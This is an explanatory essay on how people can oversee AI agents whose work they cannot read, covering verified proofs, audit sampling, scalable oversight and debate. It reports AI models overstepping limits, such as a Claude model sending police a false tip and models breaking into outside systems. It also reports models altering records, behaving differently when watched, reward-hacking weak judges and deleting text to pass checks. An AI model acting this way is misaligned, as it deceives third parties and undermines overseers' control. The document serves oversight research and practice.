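Digital signatures have the same weakness. To sign a file, a program calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's exact contents, and combines it with the signer's private key, a secret number, to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature belongs to that file and that the file has not changed since. But the calculation does not involve what the signer saw on the screen. If an agent displays a payment of ¥88,000 but submits one of ¥880,000 for signature,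 the signature on the larger payment is still valid.

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit by getting staff to approve a transaction they could not easily read. Several people had to approve the transfer. The thieves had tampered with the web page where these approvers reviewed transactions, so it displayed a routine transfer but sent a different transaction to their signing devices. The devices showed technical data that was hard to interpret, and the approvals gave the thieves control of the wallet. The FBI blamed North Korea.

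Requiring several signatures usually protects against one careless or dishonest person. It did little here because the signers relied on the same page, so if it misled one of them, it would almost certainly mislead the others. An AI agent that both prepares a payment and describes it to the principal creates the same risk even without a thief, because an error in the amount could appear in the payment but not in the agent's description.

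The signer therefore needs a display that the proposing system cannot control. A separate device or app should receive the exact transaction, decode it and show who gets the money, how much, and what else will change. It should refuse anything it can't decode. Similarly, under European rules for online payments, the bank must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the approval code works only for that amount and payee.

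An independent display can still fail if the signer doesn't know what it should show. A tenant who checks the landlord's account number on the bank's screen against the agent's message learns only whether the agent was consistent, because both numbers came from the agent. The number used for comparison should come from the lease or an earlier payment.

No device can decode a Japanese lease in this way, so the tenant needs the translator to read the exact file. The translator then calculates the file's hash and sends it directly to the tenant, who calculates the hash of the file they are about to sign. SHA-256, a common method, produces a string of 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string. If the two strings match, the tenant is signing the file that the translator read and approved. The check is worth a few minutes because courts seldom excuse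 people for signing something they could not read.

### A proof too long for anyone to read

In some formats, a program can check everything that matters, and the principal needs to read very little. For example, in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. Reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months.

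Nobody had to read the whole proof, because a small program at the core of Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. An invalid step fails no matter who wrote it or why. The day after the proof's release, following several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports computer checks that also confirmed it. Using more than one checker guards against a mistake in the kernel.

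People still have to confirm that the theorem is the right one. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lies on a particular line. Stating it in Lean takes only a few lines of code. If the file had defined "zeta function" as something with no zeros, the kernel would have accepted a correct proof of a worthless statement. Someone also has to check that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, using the list of assumptions that Lean can produce.

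An agent's work, such as a letter, is usually harder to check when it is longer, but a longer Lean proof only takes the computer more time. The few lines that need human judgment stay the same length, and many experts can examine them. A person who can't read Lean still depends on those experts, but only for those lines.

### Which documents a program can check

A contract or payment can have this property only if somebody can state the requirement precisely and a program can check whether the document meets it. Most documents partly meet these conditions.

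| Document | What a program can check | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | Payee, amount and monthly limit | Whether the principal owes the money |
| Tax or visa form | Missing answers, sums and date formats | Whether the answers are true |
| Website instructions | Which pages they cover | Whether they are the right way to hide a page |
| Contract based on a standard form | Whether each clause matches the published wording | What any new or altered clause does |
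| Court filing | Whether cited cases exist and quotations match | Whether the cases support the argument |

Payments are the easiest to oversee. The tenant can tell the bank to send no more than ¥85,000 a month, and only to the landlord's account. The agent then can't exceed that limit, even if it reasons badly. A programmer could go further and have an agent write payment software and a proof that the software never pays more than the limit. The programmer would need to read the limit and the definitions behind it, but not the proof.

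Facts outside the computer are harder to check automatically. A program can hold the fitter's fee until someone reports that the heater works, but it can't check whether the report is true. A visa form with the wrong date of entry can pass every automatic check, as long as the date is possible.

The shop owner who wants to keep search engines away from one private page can test the agent's file without understanding it. They list that page and ten others that customers should find, then run the list through a program that reads the file as a search engine would. If all eleven pages are blocked, the file blocks the whole website. If only the private page is blocked, the file probably does what the owner asked. But the test doesn't reveal that anyone can open the file and read the private page's address in it. The owner should have asked for a password on the page instead.

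A check can also pass because it tests the wrong property. *TeXFix-Bench* (2026) had AI models repair documents written in code that a program must convert into readable pages. Depending on the model, 13.6% to 18.5% of the repairs that made the conversion work again had lost or altered a substantial part of the text. A model can remove an error by deleting the paragraph that contains it. A principal who tests whether a file works should therefore also compare its contents with the original.

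Software can check only some parts of a contract. *PatchWrite* (2026) proposes keeping an agent's edit to a manuscript only if it passes automatic checks. It suggests that an assistant could edit a contract in a similar way, changing one clause at a time and running a compliance checker before keeping each change. Such a checker could confirm that the contract names both parties and that its payments add up to the agreed price. It couldn't settle what counts as a "reasonable" delay, because the parties may have chosen that word to avoid deciding.

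Standard forms can reduce how much of a contract a lawyer has to read closely. Suppose the homeowner's next building contract has 30 pages, and a comparison program finds that 28 match a form published by a trade body. A lawyer who knows the form can concentrate on the other two pages. The lawyer still needs the whole contract, because a new sentence that begins "Notwithstanding clause 12" can cancel a protection on an unchanged page.

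## Spot audits and what to do when they find an error

Every check before sending lets some wrong messages through, and a principal who can't read the messages doesn't know how many. In a spot audit, an expert estimates the number by reading a random sample of what the agent has already sent. The audit comes too late to stop the wrong messages it finds, but it can reveal a mistake that the agent keeps making.

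The tenant in Osaka may send only 40 messages a year, so a translator can read them all. Sampling suits a larger principal, such as a hospital whose agent sends patients 10,000 messages a month in Vietnamese.

### Running an audit

1. Keep a complete log. Save the exact text or audio of every message, the replies, the mandate in force at the time and the version of the AI model.
2. Draw the sample at random after the messages have gone out.
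3. Read a larger share of the high-stakes messages than of the routine ones.
4. Have an expert grade each error by severity.
5. Weight the results to estimate the error rate for all the messages.

The agent should not be able to change the log. In case studies by Anthropic, AI agents altered records and mislabelled a transcript. The hospital should also compare the number of messages in the log with a count the agent doesn't control, such as the one on the phone company's bill, because nobody can pick a message for a spot audit if it is missing from the log.

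If the hospital draws the sample afterwards, neither the agent nor its supplier can single out the audited messages for extra care. Audits should also look like ordinary use to the agent, because it may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that an Anthropic model in a security exercise stopped once it concluded that the system it had broken into was not part of the exercise.

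The expert needs to see the conversation around each message as well as the message itself. For example, an agent's reply agreeing to a Saturday repair visit is harmless only if the landlord's offer didn't also include a rent increase.

Three grades are enough for most purposes: minor errors, which are awkward but harmless; major errors, which would confuse readers or waste their time; and critical errors, such as a wrong dose. The hospital should count each grade separately, since smoother wording could improve an average score even while critical errors increased. Experts often disagree about errors, so a second expert should grade some of the same messages without seeing the first expert's grades.

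Weighting is necessary because the sample deliberately contains too many high-stakes messages. Here is an invented month at the hospital, counting major and critical errors together as serious:

| Messages | Sent | Read | Serious errors found | Rate | Estimated errors in all messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,500 | 150 | 3 | 2% | 190 |
| High-stakes | 500 | 150 | 12 | 8% | 40 |

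The expert found errors in 15 of the 300 sampled messages, or 5%, but this overstates the agent's estimated error rate because high-stakes messages were sampled more heavily and had more errors. Each routine message in the sample represents about 63 messages, and each high-stakes one about 3. The estimate for the whole month is therefore 190 routine errors plus 40 high-stakes errors, or 230 in 10,000 messages (2.3%). In general, if group h has N_h messages out of N, and the expert finds x_h errors in a sample of n_h, the estimated overall rate is the sum over all groups of (N_h / N) × (x_h / n_h).

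Most of that estimate comes from three errors in 150 routine messages. That result is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 5.7%, so between 40 and 540 routine messages could be faulty. The hospital can use the audit to estimate roughly how large the problem is, but a change from 2.3% to 2.8% the next month would be too small to show that the error rate had changed.

### What a clean sample shows

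The formula for the chance of an error in a long message also applies to a random sample of messages. If a share p of all messages contain an error, the chance that a sample of n messages includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a sample of 300, that chance is 95% if 1% of messages contain an error, but only 26% if 0.1% do.

If the expert finds no errors, the hospital can use the same formula to put an upper limit on the error rate. The limit is the rate p at which a sample of n messages would be clean only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean messages, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to 100 bad messages among the month's 10,000.

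| Messages read | Chance of finding a 1% rate | Chance of finding a 0.1% rate | Highest likely rate if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 0.1% |

These figures assume that the expert notices every error. If the expert notices only 70%, the chance of finding at least one error in 300 messages when 1% contain one falls from 95% to 88%, and a clean sample puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.4% instead of 1%. The figures also assume that errors are independent. Checking 300 copies of the same standard letter gives no more information than checking one, so the hospital should audit each standard text once and sample the rest.

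Spot audits can estimate how often common errors occur, but they will probably miss a rare, disastrous one. If one message in the 10,000 tells a patient to take ten times the right dose, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. Reading 3,000 messages would raise the chance to 30% but, at $40 each, would cost $120,000. Reading more of the high-stakes messages helps if the dangerous one is among them. The hospital in the example reads 150 of those 500, so it would have a 30% chance of finding the error, though the patient may already have taken the dose. A long run of clean audits is therefore no reason to stop having an expert read the most dangerous messages before they go out.

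An organisation that can pay to have 300 messages read a year should usually have 25 read each month. Suppose the agent's supplier replaces the AI model, and the new one makes a serious error in 5% of messages. Monthly audits have a 72% chance of revealing the problem within a month and a 92% chance within two. A single annual audit of 300 messages would almost certainly find it too, but perhaps eleven months later. But finding no errors in 25 messages is only weak evidence about that month, since the error rate could still be above 10%.

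### Using audits to test cheaper checks

An audit also shows how well a cheaper check, such as back-translation or quality estimation, works on the principal's own messages. Published results for these checks come from other languages, other kinds of text and usually older models. The hospital can run its cheaper check on every message, have an expert read a random sample, and compare the expert's verdicts with the check's results on that sample.

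The sample has to include messages that the check passed. If the expert reads only flagged messages, the hospital learns how many flags are false but nothing about the errors the check missed.

Suppose the check flags 1,000 of the 10,000 messages. The expert reads 100 flagged messages and finds serious errors in 14, then reads 200 unflagged ones and finds serious errors in 2. At those rates, about 140 of the 1,000 flagged messages and 90 of the 9,000 unflagged ones have serious errors, so the check probably catches about 140 of 230, or 61%. Using the raw counts would give 14 of 16, or 88%, which is too high because the expert read a larger share of the flagged messages.

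Even that figure is rough, because two errors in 200 are consistent with an error rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, the check would catch only about 30% of errors. To narrow the range, the expert has to read more unflagged messages, which is dull work because nearly all of them are fine.

If the hospital uses quality estimation, it can then adjust the score below which it holds a message. If most of the missed errors have scores just above the cut-off, raising it will catch them but also cause more false alarms. If the missed errors have excellent scores, no cut-off will help and the hospital needs another kind of check. The hospital should repeat the comparison for each language, and whenever the supplier changes the model used by the agent or the checker.

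### When audits deter

An audit may also prevent violations if someone has to pay for the ones it exposes. Suppose a company supplies the hospital's agent and promises that a person will check every message. The company saves $2 each time it skips a check, but the contract makes it pay $38 for each skipped check that an audit exposes.

When the company skips a check, it gains g if the message is not audited and loses L if it is. If the hospital audits a share a of messages, skipping a check earns the company (1 − a)g − aL on average, which is negative once a exceeds g/(g + L). With a gain of $2 and a loss of $38, the hospital has to audit more than 5% of messages to make skipping unprofitable. If auditors recognise only 70% of the skipped checks in the messages they audit, the threshold rises to about 7%.

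In theory, a larger penalty would allow fewer audits. But the company might dispute a very large penalty or be unable to pay it, and a manager under pressure this month may not consider average losses at all.

Penalties don't deter software, so they have to fall on whoever can change it or choose how to use it. That could be the supplier, through the contract, or the department that picked the agent and wrote its mandate. The tenant in Osaka uses an ordinary consumer product and probably has no such contract. The tenant suffers the consequences of the agent's mistakes, and can use an audit to learn about them but not to deter anyone.

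Penalties also deter only what a supplier chooses to do, such as skipping a check or running a cheaper model than it promised. They can't directly deter accidental errors, such as a mistranslated dose, although they may lead a supplier to test its agent more thoroughly.

Some of the best evidence that audits change behaviour comes from a randomised experiment on village road projects in Indonesia, described in *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007). It covered 608 villages in East and Central Java, according to J-PAL, a research network Olken belongs to. Some villages learned in advance that their chance of a government audit had risen from 4% to 100%. Engineers then independently estimated what each road should have cost and compared that with the village's reported spending.

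The higher audit rate reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, which more than covered the cost of the audits. By the formula, a 4% audit rate deters theft only if the penalty is more than 24 times the gain, so the room for improvement isn't surprising. But the experiment went straight from 4% to 100%, so it can't show whether auditing 10% or 20% of projects would have achieved nearly as much. It also studied people who could steal money, so it is better evidence about an agent's supplier than about the agent.

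Olken also tried encouraging villagers to monitor the projects themselves. This had little effect on average. According to the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, it reduced missing wages but not missing materials. Villagers could presumably spot a shortfall in their own pay more easily than a shortage of gravel in a road. A principal who relies on complaints from recipients may have the same problem, because the landlord will point out a payment that is too small but may not mention one that is too large.

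### Auditing the people who approve the work

Messages can pass an audit even if people approved them without understanding them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes testing the approvers' understanding directly. The paper focuses on AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and a researcher's approval of such code means little if the researcher doesn't understand it.

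In a comprehension audit, an independent expert picks a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and studies it without telling the team responsible. The team then gets short notice of a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, much like a thesis defence, where it has to explain what the work does, why it was designed that way and how it can fail. Team members may use AI to find and display files but not to answer the questions. At least one person has to understand each important aspect of the work, but nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can.

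If the team fails, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything. The company doesn't discipline individuals, since people who fear for their jobs may hide what they don't know.

Bodkin and colleagues use the same sampling formula. If a quarter of a laboratory's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. They therefore suggest combining random audits with ones guided by warning signs, such as researchers spending less time inspecting the AI's output. The audit results would also show whether those signs predict failures.

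As evidence that attention is slipping, they measured how often people commented on proposed code changes in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. The drop may partly reflect longer changes or review by other means, and the companies' own code may show a different pattern.

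No laboratory has tried these audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading standards are immature. An auditor who depends on a laboratory's goodwill for access may hesitate to fail it. Even a team that understands its work thoroughly can overlook a fault.

The idea needs adapting for a hospital manager who approves letters in Vietnamese, because the manager can't explain a text in a language they don't read. An auditor could still ask who read the Vietnamese text, what kinds of mistake that reader might miss, and what the letter was supposed to tell the patient. The manager's signature adds nothing to the check if they can't answer these questions.

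### The false tip in Philadelphia

An agent's message can go unread for months even in the principal's own language. In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, invented and carried out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, on a site where Philadelphia's police collect tips, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder. It filled in and submitted the form, claiming to recall "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page.

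The site contained no description of a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), though a note in Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

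The tip did little damage because the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. But the police objected that an AI system had presented an invention as though it came from someone who knew about a murder. They had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), so waiting for a complaint would not have revealed the error.

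According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests, and looked for the most severe incidents before milder ones. That order was sensible, but it was partly why a false statement to the police took longer to find.

A random audit would probably not have found the tip any sooner. A sample of 300 from a log of 100,000 test runs has a 0.3% chance of including any particular run. A daily list of every form the model submitted to an outside website would have been more useful, because somebody could have read the whole list or at least searched it for words such as "police". A random sample could still have provided an estimate of the share of runs that contained an incident. Rijo points out that Anthropic's report gives neither that share nor the number of incidents.

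### After finding an error

The principal should first stop the agent from sending more messages of the same kind, and keep the log intact. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. A hospital can't always stop everything, because patients might then get nothing they can read. If the error comes from one standard text, the hospital can withdraw that text. If nobody knows the cause, the hospital should stop using the agent in that language and use interpreters until someone finds it.

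The principal should then tell anyone the error could soon hurt, without waiting to find out why it happened. Anthropic told the police at least nine days after it found the tip, and said it did so as soon as its technical review was complete. The police could have used the tip on the first day, without the review. If the error is a wrong dose, an interpreter should phone the patient within the hour.

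A written correction should identify the message by its date, quote the wrong sentence, give the right one and say what the recipient should do now. A translator should write or approve the correction, since the agent that made the mistake could repeat it. If the original message accepted or promised something, the principal should also get legal advice quickly, because the other side may be entitled to rely on that message.

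One error often means the log contains others like it. The translator can list the ways of writing the mistake, and a program can search for all of them. For mistakes that no list of phrases would catch, an AI system can read the messages and flag suspicious ones for the translator.

Such searches can miss incidents. After three incidents in which its models broke into outside computer systems, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this scan overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic came across the set while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

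The principal can estimate how many messages with the error a search missed by having an expert read a random sample of the messages it cleared. If the search clears 5,000 messages and the expert finds nothing wrong in a sample of 150, the error could still be in up to 2% of the cleared messages, or about 100. If the error is dangerous, the expert should keep reading.

Finally, the principal should revise the mandate. The instructions in the Philadelphia test listed forbidden actions, but the list had a gap. A list of permitted actions is safer because anything its author forgot stays off limits. A technical block is safer still. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program Anthropic added after the earlier break-ins. It monitors for attempts to escape a test or unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic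 also tested newer blocking tools on the cases in its October report, and the tools stopped all of them. Any fix should at least stop the known cases, but the next case may look different, so the next audit should include extra messages of the kind that went wrong.

The tenant in Osaka can follow the same steps on a smaller scale. Suppose that in January a translator reads the agent's letters and finds a message that agreed to the Saturday visit without mentioning the ¥3,000 rent increase attached to it. The tenant stops the agent from sending anything and has the translator write to the landlord that the message accepted the visit but not the increase. The translator then looks for other replies that accepted a conditional offer, and the tenant adds the missing rule to the mandate. The increase is due to start in April, so the tenant has not paid any of it yet. If the translator had read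 the letters in August, the tenant might have paid five instalments, which the landlord could cite as proof of agreement.

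## What research on supervising stronger AI systems implies

The translator who read the tenant's letters could tell whether the AI agent had accepted the rent increase. AI researchers are preparing for work that no human expert can judge, because the systems doing it will know more than any of them. Their term "scalable oversight" covers methods that let a weaker supervisor reliably judge or train a more capable AI system. The tenant in Osaka is already in the weaker supervisor's position because the agent knows more Japanese, so some of these methods might help with a letter to the landlord.

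### Keeping the experts until the end

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier as a way to test oversight methods. Researchers choose a task that an AI system can do better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the system without asking the experts or reading anything they have written. The experts grade the results only at the end. A method that brings non-experts close to the experts' standard might also work on tasks that have no experts.

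Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with two kinds of multiple-choice question. Some came from school, university and professional exams, and others were about a story of roughly 5,000 words that participants had only five minutes to read. Participants could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. The researchers graded the answers with an answer key instead of using experts.

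| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

These averages come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one person from each group who had done unusually well alone. The assistant is also four years old, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

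Participants' confidence rose faster than their accuracy. Average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%. When the four participants' combined answer had a confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Some participants accepted false statements because the assistant sounded sure and they knew too little to object.

Participants asked the assistant whether each possible answer was true or false, starting a new conversation each time, and looked for contradictions. The tenant can do the same with a separate AI system, asking whether the letter accepts a charge and then, in a new conversation, whether it refuses one. Participants also asked for quotations from the story and looked them up, which worked because the story was in English.

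Most delegation in an unreadable form resembles a sandwiching test, because a qualified reader can be hired. The tenant is the non-expert, the agent is the capable but unreliable system, and the translator is the expert. The physicians who judged Chinese discharge instructions were in effect taking such a test, because bilingual colleagues had already graded the translations.

A principal can run a small test too. Before relying on back-translation for routine letters, the tenant could use it to judge ten letters, write down the verdicts, and then pay a translator to check the same letters. Few of them may contain errors, so the test would reveal only a badly flawed method.

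The participants had it easier than the tenant in two ways. They learned the right answer after every question, and they chose from four listed answers, whereas a letter can go wrong in ways nobody has listed. Principals also may not know exactly what they want. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) deals with users who can neither fully state their wishes nor check the result. A translator can tell the tenant whether the Japanese matches the English draft, but not whether the draft asks for the right thing.

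### When nobody can read the language

In *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2020) imagines a model trained on plenty of English text and plenty of Klingon, the alien language from *Star Trek*. No text appears in both languages, and nobody speaks both. The model writes each language fluently, so it has presumably learned a good deal about what Klingon words mean. Christiano asks how anyone could train it to give its best translation.

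Companies often train models by having people compare two answers and rewarding the one they prefer. When the answers are translations from Klingon, a person who doesn't know the language can judge only the English. Suppose the correct translation is "The ambassador regrets the dinner", and the model also offers "The ambassador enjoyed the dinner". If the second seems likelier, the person will probably choose it. Over thousands of comparisons, the model learns to produce English that people find believable. Because true translations are usually believable too, the model will often be right, but the people comparing its answers won't be able to tell when it is wrong.

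*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, a 2025 paper, had models produce many translations of each sentence and kept the one that an automatic scorer rated highest. This made English-to-Icelandic translations worse for all but the largest model, because the scorer could give high marks to sentences that mixed languages.

Training can make the problem worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it according to a weaker AI judge's verdicts. The model quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When a second model criticised each answer, the judge stayed accurate throughout training, although the critic can learn to exploit the judge too if nothing restrains it. The researchers could measure this only because they had the correct answers, which nobody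 would have for Klingon.

Christiano doubted that a debate between two models would solve his problem. If one translates *qapla* as "great success" and the other as "minor success", they can cite hundreds of phrases that contain the word. Each phrase is weak evidence, and interpreting it requires agreement on all its other words. The models may also be unable to produce the evidence, just as a fluent Spanish speaker usually can't list the sentences that they learned a word from.

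He suggested training a second model, a helper, in four steps:

1. The helper explains Klingon phrases in English.
2. A person reads the start of a Klingon text with these explanations and predicts the next word.
3. Training adjusts the helper so that the person's predictions improve.
4. The person then uses the same helper to judge translations.

The plan is attractive because anyone can check a prediction against the next word in the text. But a commenter pointed out that a helper could produce good predictions from bad explanations. If the next word in a list of fruit is the Klingon for "pineapple", the helper could reveal the word, or claim that the text is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. Christiano called the plan a "vague hope", because it needs some way to favour helpers that explain meanings over helpers that just know the answer. A later account, *Imitative Generalisation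 (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, describes it as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

Another commenter suggested having two models each write a complete English–Klingon dictionary and letting a judge decide which was more helpful for a randomly chosen passage. Someone objected that this would take too many resources to repeat throughout training, and that a dictionary leaves out most of what a speaker knows. A different commenter proposed starting from a passage whose opening already had a Klingon translation, and rewarding the translator for continuing that translation with text to which a Klingon-trained model assigned high probability. That would discourage gibberish, but a probable continuation can still have the wrong meaning.

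### What a whole language can settle and one letter cannot

Plausibility is a better guide to whether a translation is correct when there is a lot of text to fit. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) study how much better in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*. They are interested in sperm whales, whose clicks no person can translate, and define the correct translation as the one that a hypothetical mermaid fluent in both languages would give.

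In this theory, a translator f turns each source text x into English, and ρ(y) measures how plausible an English text y is as a translation. The method uses one translator for every text and picks the one that makes the translations most plausible as a whole, which means minimising the sum of log(1/ρ(f(x))) over all the texts.

They illustrate the idea with Welsh. Suppose someone who knows no Welsh has the sentences *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*, and knows that sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, and herring eat tiny crustaceans. *Bwytaodd* is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only sharks eat their own kind, so the repeated word *siarc* is "shark". The third sentence then makes *eog* "salmon", and the second makes *bennog* "herring". Swapping the meanings of *siarc* and *eog* would turn the first sentence into "salmon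 eat salmon", which doesn't fit.

For a language made of facts like these, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the chosen translator's error rate is very likely to be at most a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α)√(r log n / m).

Here n is the number of things English covers, r is the number the other language covers, and d is the average number of facts about each thing in English. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the two languages' facts agree, and m is the number of source sentences. Collecting more source sentences shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first, which falls only if there are more facts about each thing or the two languages' facts agree more.

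More data may not help catch a translator that always swaps "left" and "right", because nearly every sentence it produced would be plausible. It would translate "most people are right-handed" as "most people are left-handed", but that would be evidence of an error only if the speakers of the other language were mostly right-handed too.

The theory partly answers Christiano by showing that plausible translations of a rich enough language can be mostly true. But it assumes one fixed translator, chosen from a limited set. An agent that words each message afresh has much more freedom, and could make every message plausible while getting some of them wrong. The error rate is also an average over many texts, so it offers little reassurance about any one letter. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis shows how much data would be enough but doesn't give an efficient way to find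 the translator.

### One advocate or two

Researchers often compare two ways for a weaker judge to question a stronger AI system. In a consultancy, one system argues for an answer and the judge may ask it questions. In a debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and the judge picks a side. A principal who asks the agent to explain its own message is like the judge in a consultancy.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested consultancy and debate on people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their five experiments had 507 participants and covered 100 pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology, with one true and one false statement in each pair. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played the consultant and both debaters, and each debater had three turns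 of up to 100 words.

The share of participants who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterwards. With a consultant, the share went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change that chance could explain, but consultancy made people more confident.

The debate result is encouraging, but people who had read a debate were still wrong in about 42% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started lower, and with only 80 to 90 people in each group, chance could explain the difference between the two final scores. The consultant in these experiments had to defend the false statement half the time. An honest agent explaining its letter usually has a correct message to defend, so its explanations should mislead less often. They are still a poor test of the letter, because an agent that has misunderstood a word will probably explain it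 wrongly too.

Combining people's votes after they read a debate, with confident members' votes counting for more, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate afterwards didn't measurably improve accuracy further. If the tenant asks friends to judge a debate about a letter, each should write down an answer before they talk.

AI judges had mixed results. When the researchers assigned them no beliefs beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The other six models changed by amounts that chance could explain. Most of them already knew many of the facts, which left debate little to add. This fits experiments from 2023 and 2024, in which debate helped most when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see.

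Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps weaker AI judges. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic agrees or disagrees. Compared with consultancy, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. Scores rose mostly because judges approved fewer wrong answers.

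In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation makes sense. For example, a programmer told that code fails on a particular input can try that input. Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique was enough.

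The tenant could easily find a critic that reads Japanese better than they do, but would have to take most of what it said about Japanese on trust.

### A debate over one clause

Some claims about Japanese are exceptions. Suppose the tenant moves out, and the English draft says "Please return my deposit, minus the cost of repairing any damage I caused." The agent writes *Shikikin kara genjō kaifuku hiyō o sashihiite henkan shite kudasai*. A separate system translates this back as "Please return the deposit after deducting the cost of restoring the original condition." The tenant worries that this could include repainting walls that have only faded.

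The tenant asks two AI systems from different companies to debate the sentence, with one defending it and the other attacking it. Both must explain how the tenant could check each claim.

| Claim | How to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker: the letter offers to pay the "full amount" (*zengaku*) | Search the letter for the characters 全額 | They are not there, so it does not use that word |
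| Both: *genjō kaifuku* means "restoring the original condition" | Look it up in a dictionary | True, but it leaves the question of wear open |
| Defender: in Japanese tenancy law, the phrase excludes ordinary wear | Read Article 621 of Japan's Civil Code beside the government's English translation | True as a general rule |
| Attacker: this lease makes the tenant pay for wear anyway | Read the lease | Needs someone who reads Japanese |
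| Attacker: the landlord will take the sentence as an offer to pay for redecorating | Compare many similar letters | Needs someone who knows Japanese lettings |

A dictionary can show what a word can mean, but not which meaning a reader will choose. Parallel texts, which give the same passage in two languages, come closer to showing this because they give the phrase in context. The four characters 原状回復 in the letter also appear in the heading of Article 621, so the tenant can match them by eye and then read the rule in English.

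The last claim is the *qapla* problem on a small scale. The debaters could cite fifty letters, but the tenant would see them only in the debaters' translations. *Translate-R1*, published in June 2026, deals with a similar problem when AI judges know a language poorly. It has the judge compare the English original with a back-translation. The judge can then read both texts, but its evidence includes any mistakes in the back-translation.

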